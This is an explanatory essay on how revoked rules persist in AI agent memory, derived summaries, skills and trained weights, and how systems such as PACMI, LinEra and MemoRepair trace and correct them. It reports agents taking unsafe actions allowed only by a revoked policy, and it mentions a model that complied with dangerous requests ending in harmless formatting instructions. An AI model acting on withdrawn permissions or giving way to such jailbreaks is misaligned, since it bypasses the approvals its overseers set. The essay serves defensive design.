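Anyone who finds a revoked record needs to know what replaced it, who made the change, when it took effect and how much of the record no longer applies. Suppose the head of engineering allowed single review for all small fixes, then withdrew that permission only for the checkout page. If the system marked the whole record as revoked, the agent would wrongly stop using single review on the internal website. Lawyers have the same problem with a red flag on *Chevron*, which doesn't show how much of the decision has lost its authority.

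The effective date matters for work already in progress. A team that started a release on Monday with one reviewer, as the rule then allowed, may not be able to find a second by Tuesday. Like a buyer who retracts a waiver, the head of engineering could give reasonable notice. The change would then apply only to releases that start after Wednesday, unless the risk is serious enough to stop all releases immediately.

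She also has to reach the agents and engineers who have already read the old rule. An agent that retrieved it an hour ago still has the text in its context, and a filter on the store won't affect that agent until it searches again. The system could notify every agent that retrieved the record for a task still in progress, or require a fresh search immediately before each deployment. The fresh search is more reliable because it doesn't depend on a complete list of readers. She will also need to message engineers who have planned their week around single review.

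## Correcting what was built on a revoked record

By the time a company revokes a rule, people and agents may have used it to write documents or train models. If the head of engineering withdraws "one reviewer is enough", the rule may survive in a summary of last quarter's work, notes that another agent copied, the team's documentation, or a model that the company trained on its logs. Marking the original record as revoked doesn't mark any of these.

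Memory systems write many records from other records. *Forget the Lineage* (2026) describes a run in which a model produced 967 derived memories from 2,795 turns of conversation. Such systems also show the model its earlier memories as it writes new ones. Deleting a memory can still leave a copy. For example, version 2.2.1 of mem0 saves the old text of a deleted memory in its history table.

### Decisions written back into memory

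In the main experiment by Shen and colleagues, the agents never wrote to memory. In a further test on Graphiti, whenever an agent chose the unsafe action that a revoked policy had allowed, the researchers saved its decision to memory. New agents then worked on a related task at three later steps. The new agents used the same filter that had prevented every unsafe action in the main experiment.

| How the decision entered the store | Stored as current | Unsafe actions at the three later steps |
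|---|---|---|
| Directly, as a record | 356 of 356 | 71.6%, 79.5%, 83.1% |
| Through Graphiti's normal intake | 22 of 358 | 7.5%, 7.8%, 12.8% |

The filter removed the revoked policy but let the saved decision through, because nobody had revoked the decision. The second row looks much better mainly because Graphiti's intake discarded most of the decisions. When Graphiti kept a decision as current, the next agent acted unsafely in 19 of 22 runs. An application that deliberately logs its agents' decisions is closer to the first row.

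Preferring newer records could make this worse, because the agent made its decision after the current policy took effect. A court that follows an overruled case by mistake doesn't revive that case, but a memory system that sorts by date might revive the revoked record by ranking the agent's decision above the current policy.

### How PACMI follows the links

A system could catch such decisions if each one kept a link to the records behind it. Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *PACMI*, propose a method that uses these links, which they call Provenance-Aware Cascading Memory Invalidation. It gives every record one of four states:

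- Active: the agent can rely on it now.
- Needs verification: something it depends on has changed, so it ranks lower in searches.
- Historical only: it mainly serves questions about the past.
- Superseded: newer evidence has replaced it.

In the paper's hotel-booking example, a memory supports a claim, and a decision uses that claim. Suppose the memory $m_1$ is that Hotel X has rooms on January 10, the claim $c_1$ is that Hotel X suits the trip, and the decision $d_1$ is to recommend it:

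$$m_1 \xrightarrow{\text{supports}} c_1 \xrightarrow{\text{used by}} d_1$$

The agent then learns that Hotel X is sold out on January 10. PACMI proceeds as follows:

1. A language model compares the news with up to six stored records and classifies each relation, for example as an update, a contradiction or unrelated. Fixed rules check its answers. The news updates $m_1$, which becomes superseded.
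2. PACMI follows the "supports" link, and $c_1$ becomes needs verification.
3. It follows the "used by" link, and $d_1$ becomes historical only.
4. Another memory, such as that Hotel X is near the station, stays active. Its text resembles $m_1$, but it doesn't depend on it.

PACMI keeps the text of every record and adjusts each record's search ranking according to its state. If a question assumes an outdated fact, a separate check adds the old and new facts to the agent's prompt.

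When several links lead to one record, PACMI applies the state furthest down the list. This can be too strict. If a recommendation rested on two claims and one of them failed, the recommendation would become "historical only", even if the other claim was enough to justify it.

The ranking can also be too lenient toward superseded records. For questions about the present, PACMI adds 0.12 to an active record's score and subtracts 0.22 from a superseded one's. As with the penalties Shu tested, a superseded record can still outrank an active one if it is similar enough to the question.

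Wang and colleagues tested PACMI on 100 constructed cases with three questions each. It answered 99% correctly, compared with 90% for the best alternative, which links related records but doesn't track whether they are still valid. The difference came entirely from questions that assumed an outdated fact, where PACMI scored 97% and the alternative 71%. A method that rewrote old records in place correctly answered only 42% of the questions about the past. For instance, after it replaced Berlin with Singapore as a user's home, it could no longer identify where the user had lived before.

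Following the links contributed little to PACMI's score. Without that step, errors rose from 3 to 11 out of 300, which could be chance ($p = 0.057$). Without the check for outdated assumptions, errors on the questions that contained such an assumption rose from 3 to 50 out of 100. Each case had only six old records, and PACMI nearly always showed the agent the new evidence, so the agent could often correct itself without the labels. In a large store, the agent might not see that evidence.

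PACMI's three errors all came after it had detected the outdated assumption. In one, PACMI notified the agent that a user had moved from London to San Francisco, but the agent answered only that London was out of date and didn't name San Francisco. In another, a user's investment profile had changed, and the agent gave generic advice for the new profile instead of stating that its memory contained no specific recommendation.

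A more serious limitation is that the researchers supplied the links. Every case also had the same chain of three records, all of them affected, so the test couldn't show whether PACMI withdraws too much.

### Missing links and excessive ones

Real memory systems often lack these links. Ding and colleagues point out that when a summary loses information, it also destroys the trail a later correction would have to follow. One remedy is to treat everything the model could see when it wrote a record as a source of that record. *A Survey on Long-Term Memory Security in LLM Agents* (Lin, Hao and colleagues, 2026) describes a system called LinEra that does this.

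LinEra's results depended on how much text the model summarized at once. When the model had summarized whole sessions, deleting 1% of the turns in ten conversations erased 73% of the derived memories, and the agent's question-answering score fell from 27.8 to 13.8. When it had summarized four turns at a time, the same deletion erased 3.8% of the memories, and the score fell only from 31.8 to 30.7. A system whose records may need correcting should therefore summarize in small pieces.

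Derived records may also be worth repairing. *AfterDeleteBench* (2026) includes a method that retires any summary with a deleted source and rebuilds it from the sources that remain. *MEMOREPAIR* (Zhao, Dai and colleagues, 2026) first withdraws everything derived from the invalid record, then rebuilds what it can and republishes only the replacements that pass a check.

Six existing memory systems left 70 to 94% of the affected records available to agents, while MemoRepair left none. Its design guarantees this result if the links are complete, so the amount it restored is more informative. After corrections, it republished 45% of the repairable records in one benchmark and 33% in the other. After deletions, which supply no replacement for the source, it republished 22% and 5%.

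Removing a bad source may achieve little if what was built on it remains. In *When Self-Evolution Backfires* (Shang, Xu and colleagues, 2026), an agent wrote reusable skills after each round of tasks, with its earlier skills in view. Its performance peaked in the third round and then fell, partly because flawed skills shaped later ones. Removing the flawed source skills recovered only 17% of the loss. According to Lin and colleagues, also removing the skills derived from them recovered more of the loss, but not all of it. These skills were flawed rather than unauthorized, but a revoked rule can spread in the same way.

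### When an agent can check only a few sources

Even with complete links, an agent with hundreds of records can't reopen every source before it acts. In *When Stale Constraints Go Unchecked*, Nakayashiki (2026) gave agents six one-line memories, each linked to its source, and let them check two. According to one memory, a targeted discount had hurt customer retention and the company must not use it again. A newer record had withdrawn that prohibition, but the memory hadn't changed. A competitor then cut its prices again, which made the discount tempting.

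An agent that checked this memory received the old source and the newer record together. Nakayashiki compared three policies, each with two checks. The agent chose both, or the software used one of them on the outdated memory, or the software used one on a different memory chosen at random. These are the decisions that followed the current record:

| Test | Agent chose both checks | One check went to the outdated memory |
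|---|---|---|
| Discount, six models | 34 of 150 | 145 of 150 |
| Choice of supplier, six models | 36 of 150 | 146 of 150 |
| Discount, ten other models | 92 of 250 | 247 of 250 |

The supplier figures come from a second run, done after Nakayashiki found a contradictory deadline in the text used for the first. In a repeat of the discount test, a check on a different, randomly chosen memory raised the share of correct decisions by only about 7 points, which may be due to chance.

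In the first test, all 32 agents that reached the newer record by their own choice followed it. But agents checked the memory in 20% of runs when it stated the prohibition, compared with 67% when Nakayashiki removed the prohibition from the memory's text. The study doesn't establish why they checked less often when the prohibition was stated.

In a later test, agents that could check four of the six memories looked at the outdated one 89% of the time, compared with 17% for agents that could check two. Nakayashiki also tested a one-sentence instruction in a store with three prohibitions. When agents with two checks were told to prefer memories that limit an action under consideration, correct decisions rose from 16 of 150 to all 150. Showing the date of the latest source record had no clear benefit.

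The instruction suited this store because the outdated prohibition applied to the action that had become tempting. The policy of checking the outdated memory isn't practical in general either, because it requires knowing which memory is outdated. In a deployment, though, a company knows in advance that the approval rule matters, so its software can look it up every time.

The study also tested an outdated prohibition, whereas "one reviewer is enough" is an outdated permission. Agents may check permissions more often, since Nakayashiki's earlier work found that they mostly check memories that support their existing plan.

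### Decisions learned into weights

If a company trains a model on its deployment logs, the rule "one reviewer is enough" can end up in the model's weights, where there is no record to mark or filter. The model may then skip the second review even if its memory is empty.

The company can try to find the training examples that taught the habit. Xiao and Aranguri (2026) did this in *Probe-Based Data Attribution* for OLMo 2, a language model that complied with dangerous requests when they ended with harmless formatting instructions. The model was trained partly on pairs of answers, with one answer in each pair labeled as better. Xiao and Aranguri compared the model's internal activity on these pairs with its activity on test prompts, then ranked the pairs by similarity.

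Retraining the model without the top-ranked pairs reduced the behavior by 63%, and retraining it with their labels switched reduced the behavior by 78%. This is strong evidence that the method found real causes, but about a fifth of the behavior remained even with the labels switched. *On Representational and Functional Alignment of Training Data Attribution Methods* (2026) warns that a single type of attribution may give an incomplete picture, and that someone could choose whichever method supports the claim they want to make.

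Machine unlearning methods are meant to remove the influence of particular data from a trained model without retraining it from scratch. According to *A Comprehensive Evaluation of LLM Unlearning Robustness under Multi-Turn Interaction* (2026), some studies suggest that many of these methods mainly suppress the model's answers and leave the knowledge in place. Researchers have restored "unlearned" knowledge with a little further training, sometimes on unrelated data.

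*Machine Unlearning for Large Language Models* (Xu, Du and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, concludes that testing a model can't yet show that information is gone from a system that also has outside memory and receives later updates. An agent could pick up the old approval rule again from a forgotten template. Deployment software that refuses any release with fewer than two approvals is a better safeguard, because it works whatever the model has learned.

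### Completed, pending and future actions

After correcting the memory, a company still has to decide what to do about actions that relied on the old record. When a court overrules a precedent, the new rule usually governs open cases but may leave final ones closed. *Loper Bright* ended the doctrine behind earlier holdings but let those holdings stand. A company can similarly separate an agent's pending actions from its completed ones.

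If an action complied with a rule that was valid at the time, its result should normally stand, but the agent shouldn't cite it as a reason to do the same again. If the action is still pending, the new rule should normally apply, perhaps after a period of notice. Undoing a completed action makes sense if leaving it in place would do more harm than reversing it, or if the agent never had authority for it, in which case the principal could ratify it instead.

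Companies have less reason than courts to leave finished matters closed. Retrying an old criminal case can be slow and difficult, while an engineer can often review a live release in a few minutes. But some actions, such as sending an email, can't be undone. Lin and colleagues note that repairing an agent's memory doesn't fix the effects the agent has already had outside that memory. The company also needs a list of what the agent did.

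### One revoked rule and four results

Suppose that in January the head of engineering allows a single reviewer for small fixes. On 1 June, after a small fix corrupts customers' orders, she revokes the rule and requires two reviewers for every release that isn't live yet.

| What the old rule produced | What happens on 1 June | What remains useful |
|---|---|---|
| A change to the checkout page, live since May with one reviewer | It stays live while a second engineer reviews it | The record of how the release went |
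| A release with one approval, due on 2 June | It waits for a second reviewer | The first approval |
| A deployment template with one line for approval | The company replaces it with a version that has two | The old version, for audits |
| 500 deployment logs for training, 200 of them with one reviewer | The company stops training on the 200 until it has corrected them | What they teach about the deployment tools |

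The checkout change followed the rules, so the company shouldn't record it as a violation. PACMI might mark the decision as historical only, but that would leave the code running, and the code might damage orders too. If the second reviewer finds a fault, the company should roll the change back because of the fault, not because the rule changed later. If the agent had instead inferred the rule from its own habits, the release would have lacked proper approval, and the head of engineering would have to approve it afterwards or reverse it.

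Most of the template, including its steps for testing and backups, is still sound, so the company should rebuild it rather than delete it. The company can follow links to copies that agents made, but not to one that an engineer pasted into a team page, so it also has to search for the old wording.

The training logs are the hardest to correct. Dropping the 200 logs would discard what can be learned from them about the tools, and adding a second reviewer who never existed would falsify them. The company could archive the originals and add a note to the training copies that the old rule ended on 1 June and the same release would now need two reviewers. Xiao and Aranguri's results suggest that correcting a lesson may work better than removing it, but they didn't test notes of this kind.

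If the company has already trained a model on the logs, it can return to the version from before that training and retrain that version on the corrected copies. It should then test the new model on small fixes without mentioning the rule. A hundred successes would not prove that the model always does the second review, because a model that skips it 3% of the time would still pass all hundred tests about 5% of the time ($0.97^{100} \approx 0.048$). The company should also repeat the test after each update, since further training can bring back behavior that an earlier correction suppressed.
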